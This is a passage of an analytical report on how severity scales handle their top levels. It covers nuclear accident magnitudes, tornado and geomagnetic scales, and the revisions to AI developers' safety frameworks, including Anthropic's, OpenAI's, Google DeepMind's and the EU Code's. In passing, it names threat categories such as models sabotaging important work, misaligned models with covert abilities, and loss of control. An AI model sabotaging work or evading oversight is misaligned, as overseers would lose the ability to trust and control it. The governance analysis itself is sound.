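Counting the noble gases at full weight doesn't give 7.9 either. The usual estimate of about 10 million curies is 370,000 TBq, or magnitude 6.9. Datesman (2020), in *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry*, argues that people near the plant received much higher doses than officials believe, but even his figure of 22 million curies of xenon-133 gives only 7.2.

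Smythe defends the ranking in *Nuclear accidents* by arguing that magnitude need not match impact, as a deep earthquake can be huge and do little damage. He also argues that American authorities suppressed evidence of the accident's severity, and cites a study of cancer rates near the plant. The earthquake comparison doesn't help, because his magnitude includes the conversion factors, which remove the noble gases. As for suppressed evidence, 3.7 million TBq would require about twice the iodine-131 that escaped at Chernobyl, or slightly more than all its caesium, from a reactor whose containment held, and officials would have had to miss nearly all of it.

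Smythe's other figures are also higher than the official ones, apart from Chernobyl's.

| Accident | Smythe's release (TBq) | Smythe's magnitude | Release by the IAEA's method (TBq) | Magnitude from that release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 5,200,000 | 8.0 | 5,200,000 | 8.0 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 3,700,000 | 7.9 | about 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 1,592,000 | 7.5 | 374,000–770,000 | 6.9–7.2 |
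| Kyshtym, 1957 | 1,000,000 | 7.3 | 20,500 | 5.6 |

Smythe considered whether the gap in his data might be an error. He calculated that closing it would require lowering Kyshtym's magnitude by 1.6, Fukushima's by 1.2 and Three Mile Island's by 1.0, which he thought highly unlikely. The IAEA's method lowers Kyshtym's by 1.7 and Three Mile Island's by 6.9, both more than he required, but lowers Fukushima's by less. That leaves two accidents above magnitude 6 in 60 years, or one every 30 years, which is the INES figure he had set out to correct.

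The formula still gives sensible answers for sensible inputs. But a mistaken estimate of the release at Three Mile Island gave the accident a rating close to Chernobyl's on Smythe's scale, while on INES it could never have raised the rating above level 7. On an unbounded scale, errors in the measurement carry over fully into the rating.

### Ranking accidents by cost

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, ranked nuclear accidents by cost. They collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including destroyed property, emergency response, cleanup, evacuation, lost output and legal claims. They added $6 million for each death. Only 72 of the accidents had an INES rating. The share with a rating was 74 percent in Western Europe and 20 percent in North America.

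They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against the INES level:

log₁₀(cost in millions of dollars) = 0.64 + 0.43 × level.

On this line, accidents at each level cost about 2.7 times as much as those one level below, far from the factor of ten that INES aims for. Fukushima cost $166 billion. The base-10 logarithm of that cost in millions of dollars is 5.22, which corresponds to a level of about 10.6. Chernobyl, at $32 billion, comes out at 9.0. The Fukushima estimate depends on extending the line more than three levels past the top of the scale, and moving the slope by one standard error in either direction gives a range of about 9 to 13. INES is also not meant to measure cost, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge.

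Ranking nuclear accidents by cost instead of release reverses the order of the two worst. Fukushima released far less radioactive material than Chernobyl but cost five times as much. The size of a release is a property of the accident, like an earthquake's magnitude, while the cost depends on what is downwind, how much property there is worth, and how thoroughly the government decides to evacuate and clean up. Wheatley and colleagues see this as the advantage of measuring in dollars, since the same release can do very different damage in different places. It also means that an accident can have a high cost and a very small release. A 1955 accident at Sellafield in Britain released 0.0002 TBq but, by their figures, cost $2.9 billion, more than Three Mile Island.

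In *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, Wheatley and Sornette (2015) say that Fukushima cost sixty times as much as Three Mile Island despite releasing less, and suggest this is because there was little property near Three Mile Island. The lower release is Smythe's figure, but by the IAEA's method Fukushima released several hundred thousand times more than Three Mile Island, so the difference in cost needs no special explanation.

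The cost of an accident can also be disputed. If each death is valued at $6 million, the highest of the disputed estimates of later deaths from Chernobyl comes to about $96 billion, three times the total that Wheatley and colleagues give for the whole accident. Anyone who accepted that estimate would have to place Chernobyl much closer to Fukushima in cost.

Wheatley and colleagues also found that the largest accidents are bigger than the pattern of smaller ones predicts. In many kinds of disaster, size and frequency follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by the same factor. The releases in Smythe's list fit such a law up to about magnitude 5, but four larger accidents sit far above it. If a single law applied to all the releases, a fit this poor would occur by chance about 1 time in 25, according to a statistical test. The researchers call these outliers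 "dragon-kings", meaning extremes that arise through a different mechanism from smaller events, such as an unstoppable chain of failures.

Two of the four are Three Mile Island and Kyshtym. With the IAEA's figures for those accidents, 14 remain above magnitude 3.5, the test's threshold. A power law refitted to the 12 smaller ones predicts about one accident of magnitude 6.9 or more, and there were two. Chance would produce at least two roughly one time in five, so the release data only weakly support the existence of a separate kind of accident.

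The cost data are better evidence, since they don't rely on Smythe's list. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of all the damage in 174 accidents. But the tests for outliers among the costs gave odds of only about 1 in 10, and Wheatley and colleagues still treated the costs as a single very uneven power law in part of their analysis. Under that law, accidents that cost ten times as much are only about 3.5 times rarer, and the average cost is infinite unless somebody sets a maximum. They expect about $1.5 billion of damage a year if Fukushima is the worst possible case, about $5.4 billion if the worst case is ten times Fukushima, and about $20 billion if it is a hundred times Fukushima. A measure without an upper limit can be used to rank past accidents, but not to determine how bad accidents can get.

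### A quantity that can be measured at every size

Researchers have also extended a scale for magnetic storms, the disturbances that the Sun causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The Kp index rates activity across the planet from 0 to 9 every three hours, so the strongest storms all score 9. The Hpo indices, developed at the German research centre GFZ, use the same kind of magnetometer readings but cover periods of 30 or 60 minutes and continue past 9. They keep to Kp's numbers for ordinary activity, much as moment magnitude kept to the older magnitudes. The extension was possible because magnetometers had recorded how far the field moved in the storms that Kp rated 9.

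Each of these scales relies on a physical quantity that keeps growing with the event, and on an instrument that can measure it as it grows. Fault area and slip mean the same thing in a magnitude 6 earthquake as in a magnitude 9.5, and seismologists can check one method of measuring them against another. At Tohoku, for example, the region that generated the tsunami was about 550 kilometres long and 200 wide. If the fault had slipped 9 metres on average over that area, in rock of typical stiffness, the moment would be about 4 × 10²⁹ dyne-centimetres, which gives a magnitude of 9.0.

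Radioactive releases are harder to measure than earthquakes. The quantity is well defined once people agree on the conversion factors, but nobody can measure it directly at a burning reactor, and the highest estimate for Fukushima is more than four times the lowest. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, that is a difference of about 0.6, which is small enough to tell a 7 from an 8 but too large to tell a 7.2 from a 7.4. The financial cost of an accident is known only years later.

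Removing the top level of a scale helps only if the scale is based on a quantity that can keep increasing past that level. The scales for hurricanes, nuclear releases and coral heat could be extended because they were already based on wind speed, terabecquerels and degree heating weeks. The usual test score for an AI model stops at 100 percent, so removing the highest level from a framework would not give anyone a larger number to report.

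## AI frameworks that define upper levels as models approach them

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, decided to define the levels of its safety framework one at a time, each before its models reached the level below it. The company has published nine versions of its policy, so anyone can see what happened to the levels it left undefined.

### Levels for systems nobody had built

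Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each ASL linked a model's dangerous abilities to the precautions Anthropic had to take before training or releasing it. The policy covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

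| Level | Models at this level | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful; Anthropic put Claude 2 here | Basic security, rules for users, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than from search engines and textbooks, or early signs that the model can replicate on its own | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; no release if expert testers find a risk of catastrophic misuse |
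| ASL-4 and above | Not defined | Not defined |

Anthropic gave two reasons for the blank row. Scientists can study the pathogens covered by the highest biosafety levels because those pathogens exist, whereas nobody had built the systems that ASL-4 would describe. Anthropic also thought that any definition written in 2023 would almost certainly not last. It did publish a guess about ASL-4, but warned that the final version would probably look very different, and called the approach "building the airplane while flying it". The designers of the nuclear event scale could work down from Chernobyl, but Anthropic had no comparable event to use as a reference.

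Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, ASL-5 by the time it reached ASL-4, and so on, so that the model in training would always have a written level above it. Otherwise, ASL-3 would have been an open-ended top category, with the same safeguards for every model in it. During training, staff would test each model for warning signs of ASL-3. If they found any, they would stop training until the ASL-3 security measures were in place and the tests for ASL-4 existed, then resume while watching for signs of ASL-4. Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind. Without that promise, the commitment to define levels in advance would have had little effect.

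Anthropic worded the rule in several ways that require different things. In one part of the policy it promised to define "ASL-4", and in another to define "ASL-4 evaluations", the tests that would show a model had reached that level. In its announcement, it promised to write the ASL-4 measures, meaning the precautions themselves, before it reached ASL-3. The tests would not by themselves establish what precautions a dangerous model needs.

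### October 2024: the numbers move from models to safeguards

Version 2.0 took effect thirteen months later. Until then, "ASL" had referred to both models and safeguards, as Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). From version 2.0 it referred only to safeguards, and separate capability thresholds triggered them. One threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a new one covered models that can significantly advance AI development. Version 2.0 also made the ASL-3 safeguards less prescriptive, specifying required outcomes instead of detailed measures, and left the ASL-4 safeguards blank.

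Under one of the 2023 definitions, a model that succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to replicating on its own would have counted as ASL-3. By 2024, Anthropic thought such a model would not need ASL-3 safeguards, so it made that result a checkpoint that only prompts more testing and faster preparation.

Version 2.0 also weakened the early warning that the rule depended on. The first policy had required a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. On its policy page, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and judged the risk minimal because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale. But if a company doesn't know how far its models are from a threshold,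 it can't tell how long it has to write the next level.

### March and May 2025: Anthropic gives up the rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* came closest to defining the upper levels. It took effect on 31 March 2025 with four numbered thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3 |
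| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state program | ASL-4 expected, with details in "a future update" |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risks from a model with the wrong goals are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of "effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by state-level attackers, plus a written case |

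The numbers of the capability thresholds and the safety levels no longer matched, since a model at AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks because it wasn't clear where the threshold should be or what safeguards it would require. It left out persuasion because persuasion wasn't yet understood well enough.

In the changelog for the same version, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the ASL-4 tests by the time it developed ASL-3 models. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the promise added needless complexity. It would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. It also set a new deadline for describing the safeguards that go with each threshold: as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reaches it. Anthropic thus gave up a full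 level of advance notice, because the ASL-4 definition was now due when a model reached ASL-4 rather than ASL-3.

The notice would have mattered almost immediately. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the same thresholds but made one change to the ASL-3 security standard, which now excluded all sophisticated insiders instead of only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic thought that the threats at this level didn't depend on such insiders. Later that month it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time, as a precaution.

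At that point ASL-4 consisted of two thresholds, each described in about a sentence, and an indication of which attackers its security should stop. It had no deployment standard. By the loosest wording of the 2023 rule, Anthropic had partly kept its promise because it had named the capabilities, but it had not written the ASL-4 measures that its announcement had promised. This did not break a rule then in force, because Anthropic had withdrawn the 2023 rule less than two months earlier.

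### February 2026: the unilateral pause goes

Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4. In a post introducing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) still described the higher levels as "largely undefined" and gave three reasons for restructuring the policy instead of completing them. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, partly because its models now passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels alone, and Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that the highest of RAND's five levels of security for AI models is "currently not possible".

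Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives each threshold a description instead of a number and lists two sets of safeguards for it. The company intends to carry out the first set whatever its competitors do. The second set is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk reliably low.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
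|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models that help expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
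| Models in positions where they could sabotage important work | Regular reports on the models, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Models that automate or dramatically speed up research | Ambitious security projects, central records of AI development, tests of the models' alignment, outside review | Security near RAND's fourth level, protection against malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and evidence that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophe by themselves |

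The second row shows how Anthropic's plans for ASL-4 changed. In 2025 Anthropic expected that a model able to help a state program develop weapons would need ASL-4 safeguards. For a similar threshold in 2026, it commits only to protections no weaker than ASL-3. It recommends stronger protections to the industry, but says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

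The promise to pause changed in the same way. Every version up to 2.2 kept it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Version 3.0 keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that meets the automated research threshold. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither duty applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, although the company says it remains free to pause. Anthropic justified the change with this case, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace.

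Anthropic answered a similar question differently in 2023. In a footnote to its first policy, it said that the risk from a model should not count as lower because other companies' language models were already dangerous. Its stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic now uses numbered levels only to describe the safeguards it already has in place. For future models, the company found a list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. The August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, supports its case that misaligned models pose little risk with eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and then lists ways the case could be wrong. A reader can dispute each claim more easily than a level number, but nobody can check an argument the way they can check whether a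 company has installed a required lock.

### One threshold in four wordings

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new weapons from effects "far beyond" those of COVID-19 to effects comparable to or worse than the pandemic's, but it now also requires that the model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds.

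The threshold for automated research changed most often. In March 2025 it was "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". In February 2026 it became the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. In April, version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's example, in the current text, starts from a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so the gain becomes

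9 × 9 = 81,

not 18.

Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, progress crosses Anthropic's threshold only if it is twice as fast as both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate ever observed without it. Suppose that progress without AI tools used to be ninefold a year and would by now have slowed to threefold, but AI tools are keeping it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since two threefold years make a ninefold gain, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold because progress is no faster than it used to be. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, the trend may simply continue. The rule is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but it leaves out a case in which AI accounts for half of all progress and people may find it hard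 to keep track of the research.

Anthropic reported in August that leading indicators showed progress speeding up by less than a factor of 2. METR examined the unredacted report and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR put the factor implied by Anthropic's private figures at 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate the two, just as no estimate of Chernobyl's release could place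 it reliably on one side of the threshold for a level 9.

On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amendment to the prospectus for its public share offering, that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing the judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on a doubling that it observes or expects.

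Under the 2025 policy, a model that caused dramatic acceleration would have required at least ASL-4 security. When Anthropic judged that the successor to that threshold had been met, no ASL-4 standard existed and the policy no longer called for one. Anthropic's own plan for automated research now applies, and the company has completed part of it. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic finished building an automated system for finding ways around its weapons safeguards in October 2026, nearly three months ahead of target.

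### The case for waiting

The policy's history supports Anthropic's prediction that early definitions would not last. Its 2023 trigger for autonomous replication was obsolete in 13 months. Anthropic had to revise the definition of automated research three times in 2026 alone, even though the people revising it could observe AI doing research. When the company wrote the first policy, large language models were essentially chat programs. They now browse the web, run code and take long sequences of actions on their own. A detailed ASL-4 written in 2023 would probably have covered the wrong risks, and complying with it would have taken staff time away from the real ones.

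A definition can also be more precise than the knowledge behind it. Magnitude 9.5 has a meaning for earthquakes because seismologists know which physical quantities go into it. No one had an equivalent measure of a model's ability to help with weapons, so a number in the 2023 policy would have looked like a measurement without being one. Supporters can also argue that a weak definition is worse than none, because it reassures outsiders while restricting little. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards that were easy to meet, but refused because this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

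The approach also lets a company act before a test gives a clear answer. In the prospectus announcement, for example, Anthropic declared the threshold met while saying that its current models had not shown it, which a fixed test score would not have allowed.

### The case against waiting

A company that defines a level only as its models approach it writes the definition when it has the most to lose from a strict one. Anthropic made the important changes to its policy close to when they would matter. It dropped the rule on ASL-4 less than two months before it applied ASL-3, and it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month as it applied that level. It revised the research threshold a week before the date on which METR thought the company might already have crossed it. Nine days before its shares were due to start trading, it announced that it had met the threshold, according to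 Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news article.

The timing alone doesn't prove a commercial motive. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some changes, such as the trust's new powers, made the policy stricter. The share sale may have encouraged candour, because companies face legal liability for misleading investors. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Readers still can't rule out a commercial motive, and a definition written years earlier would not have raised the question.

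Waiting to define a level also uses up the time needed to build its safeguards. Anthropic described the ASL-3 measures in September 2023 and put them into effect 20 months later. It credits the requirement to meet them with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous content. ASL-4 security would have been harder, since it had to stop state-level attackers. Under the original rule, Anthropic would have had to define ASL-4 by May 2025, about 18 months before it declared the research threshold met. Even if the definition had later needed revising, Anthropic could have used those months to start on protection against state hackers, which almost any definition of ASL-4 would call for. This weakens the argument that early definitions don't last, because the safeguards a threshold calls for may stay much the same even if its wording changes every few months.

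Critics have focused on the broken expectation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Techkoll reports that in November 2026 Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, accused the company's leaders of warning publicly about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage.

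Anthropic argues that promising to stop alone would not make anyone safer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. This argument explains why Anthropic dropped the pause, but not why it left ASL-4 undefined. A company can specify the safeguards a dangerous model would need without promising to build them alone. Anthropic did this in its 2026 industry recommendations and could have done it in 2025.

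Anthropic largely accepts the objection that it writes its own rules. Its current policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes principles for legislation that would include outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Until such laws exist, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report, and its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

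Outside reviewers can publicly disagree with these decisions, as METR did, but they can't change them and can't always show why they disagree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about the risk, but readers could not check most of the evidence behind them.

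## AI frameworks and laws that define upper levels in advance

Anthropic did not define its upper levels until its models came close to them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a European code of practice described levels that no model had reached. A meteorologist had already tried this with tornadoes and went much further.

### Tornado levels that nobody could use

In 1971 Ted Fujita of the University of Chicago proposed rating tornadoes from F0 to F12. Each level began at a wind speed of

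*V* = 14.1 × (*F* + 2)¹·⁵ miles per hour.

The constants put F1 at 73 mph, where hurricane-force wind begins on the older Beaufort scale, and F12 at roughly the speed of sound. Fujita expected no tornado above F5 and called the damage from anything stronger "inconceivable".

Instruments rarely measure the wind inside a tornado, so surveyors estimate its speed from the damage. Fujita described the typical damage for F0 to F5, but for F6 to F12 he gave little more than wind speeds, so surveyors had no way to recognise an F6. He considered rating the tornado that hit Xenia, Ohio, in 1974 an F6 but settled on F5, and no tornado ever kept a higher rating.

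In February 2007 the US National Weather Service switched to the Enhanced Fujita scale, developed by engineers and meteorologists led by Texas Tech University. The developers asked experts to estimate the wind speed needed to cause each degree of damage to 28 kinds of building, structure and tree. The highest degree of damage to a well-built house is a foundation slab swept clean, for which the experts' best estimate was 200 mph, within a range of 165 to 220 mph.

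| Level | Fujita scale begins at (mph) | Enhanced scale begins at (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 158 | 136 |
| 4 | 207 | 166 |
| 5 | 261 | 201 |
| 6 | 319 | No such level |
| 12 | 739 | No such level |

The new scale stops at EF5 because a 300 mph wind leaves the same bare slab as a 220 mph one. EF5 therefore covers any wind above 200 mph. Dropping the seven higher levels made no practical difference, since surveyors had never been able to use them.

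The revision also showed that Fujita had set the minimum wind speeds for some levels too high. He thought F5 damage took winds of 261 mph, but the experts thought 200 mph was enough. The two scales average wind over times too similar to explain the gap. Fujita used the time air takes to travel a quarter of a mile, which is about 3.4 seconds at 261 mph, and the new scale uses three-second gusts.

On 31 May 2013 a mobile radar measured winds of about 300 mph in a tornado near El Reno, Oklahoma. The Weather Service first rated it EF3 from the damage, then raised it to EF5 a few days later on the radar evidence. That August it returned the rating to EF3, because the tornado had mostly crossed open country and the damage supported nothing higher. Wind speed can keep rising past F5, and radar can sometimes measure it, but raters can't use that measurement on a scale based only on damage. A level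 defined before any event reaches it is useful only if someone could tell that an event had reached it.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". The first version, from December 2023, also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in its decisions.

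| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
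| AI self-improvement | Is worth a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model, and must protect the model against theft while developing it. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also limit the risk during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model.

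OpenAI had not worked out the Critical safeguards when it published the framework, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. In all three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Anthropic's 2023 policy also promised a pause, but it left both the dangerous capabilities and the precautions at its fourth level undefined. OpenAI did define the capabilities, which shows that a company can define a level before it knows how to make it safe.

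The instruction has weaknesses. Under a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, although another clause requires them to work. OpenAI itself judges whether they do. It may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly, show that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so it could change the threshold as models approached it.

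OpenAI set out what safeguards at its Critical level for cybersecurity had to cover only once a model had reached that level. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* (2026) placed OpenAI's Astra model at Critical and set out those requirements. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Critical, the top level in OpenAI's framework, has no upper limit, and Astra has already reached it for cybersecurity. A later model that could break into ten times as many well-defended systems as Astra would also be Critical. OpenAI could describe the difference in words or test scores, but its framework would give both models the same level.

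### Google DeepMind's levels all stop at 1

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It recommends a security level for each, based on the five security levels RAND defined.

| Critical capability level | What the model does | Recommended security |
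|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Does the same for high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm likely to follow | 2+ |
| Machine learning R&D acceleration level 1 | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
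| Machine learning R&D automation level 1 | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The framework numbers its levels but has no level 2 for any of these capabilities, so each existing level is the highest in its series and has no upper limit. Automating research calls for the strongest security, which Google DeepMind believes the whole industry must provide.

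The company says it "cannot always anticipate" which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so for any level in the table it may choose the specific measures when a model reaches that level. An earlier version of its framework, from February 2025, offered only continuing research for the level covering models that could undermine human control despite automated monitoring.

Google DeepMind handles the gap differently from OpenAI. Its framework doesn't require the company to stop development while it works out what to do. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, staff must write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body must accept it. For the research levels, this also applies to risky uses inside the company. Development can continue before these deployment safeguards are in place, but the model needs security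 that the company judges adequate.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added "tracked capability levels" below the critical ones, covering harm that would be significant but not severe, such as smaller attacks with chemical or biological weapons. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts this as an improvement but criticises the continued reliance on the company's own judgement. The new levels give earlier warning but don't divide the top of the scale, so a model that speeds up weapons work just past the threshold would still share a level with one that transforms it.

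### A European rule that keeps one tier empty

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign the Code to have an upper level, but doesn't define it. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was then doing.

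Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a company divides each major risk into tiers according to what its model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, except for the four risks the Code singles out: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The port authority from the start of this report rated spills of 20,000 tonnes and 3 million tonnes as 5, its highest level. Under the European rule, it would have to add levels until the top one was empty. Level 6 would start at 100,000 tonnes, level 7 at 1 million and level 8 at 10 million. The smaller spill would still rate 5, but the larger one would rate 7. Whenever a spill reached the top level, the authority would have to add another above it.

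But the authority could also obey the rule by adding a single level 6 that started at a billion tonnes. No spill has come near that size, so level 6 would be empty and both spills would still be rated 5. The rule requires an empty tier but doesn't limit how wide the tiers below it can be. A developer that wanted to avoid a new category could describe a distant superintelligence in its top tier and leave everything short of that in one tier below.

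The Code's other requirements make this somewhat harder. A company must justify its tiers and outline the safeguards it would need at each one. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. An unreasonably high tier would come with a very late forecast, which the EU's AI Office could question. Each revision needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

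Anthropic's original policy had a similar rule, which required it to define each level before its models reached the one below. The European rule is weaker on timing. Under the Code, a company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and must review it at least once a year after that. It could therefore write the next tier after it finished training the model that made the tier necessary, whereas Anthropic's rule was meant to produce the definition before training went further. A signatory can't change the Code, though, while Anthropic could withdraw its own rule, as it did in 2025.

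OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes the company's public summary of how it meets the Code. It has three tiers for cyberattacks, and Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in September, it therefore also placed it in Tier 3. The framework defines no higher tier, so the European rule now calls for a Tier 4.

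The same summary gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them for this risk. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks, so it may have seen more than the public.

### Fifty deaths and everything above

Capability levels describe what a model can do. Laws also need to define the harm they are meant to prevent, and those definitions have no upper limit either.

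| Text | Deaths and injuries | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025), "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, "critical harm" | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

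New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act closely follows California's law. OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Preparedness Framework* keeps the higher threshold, and its governance framework uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, to match the law. The governance framework's casualty threshold mentions only deaths, although California's also counts serious injuries.

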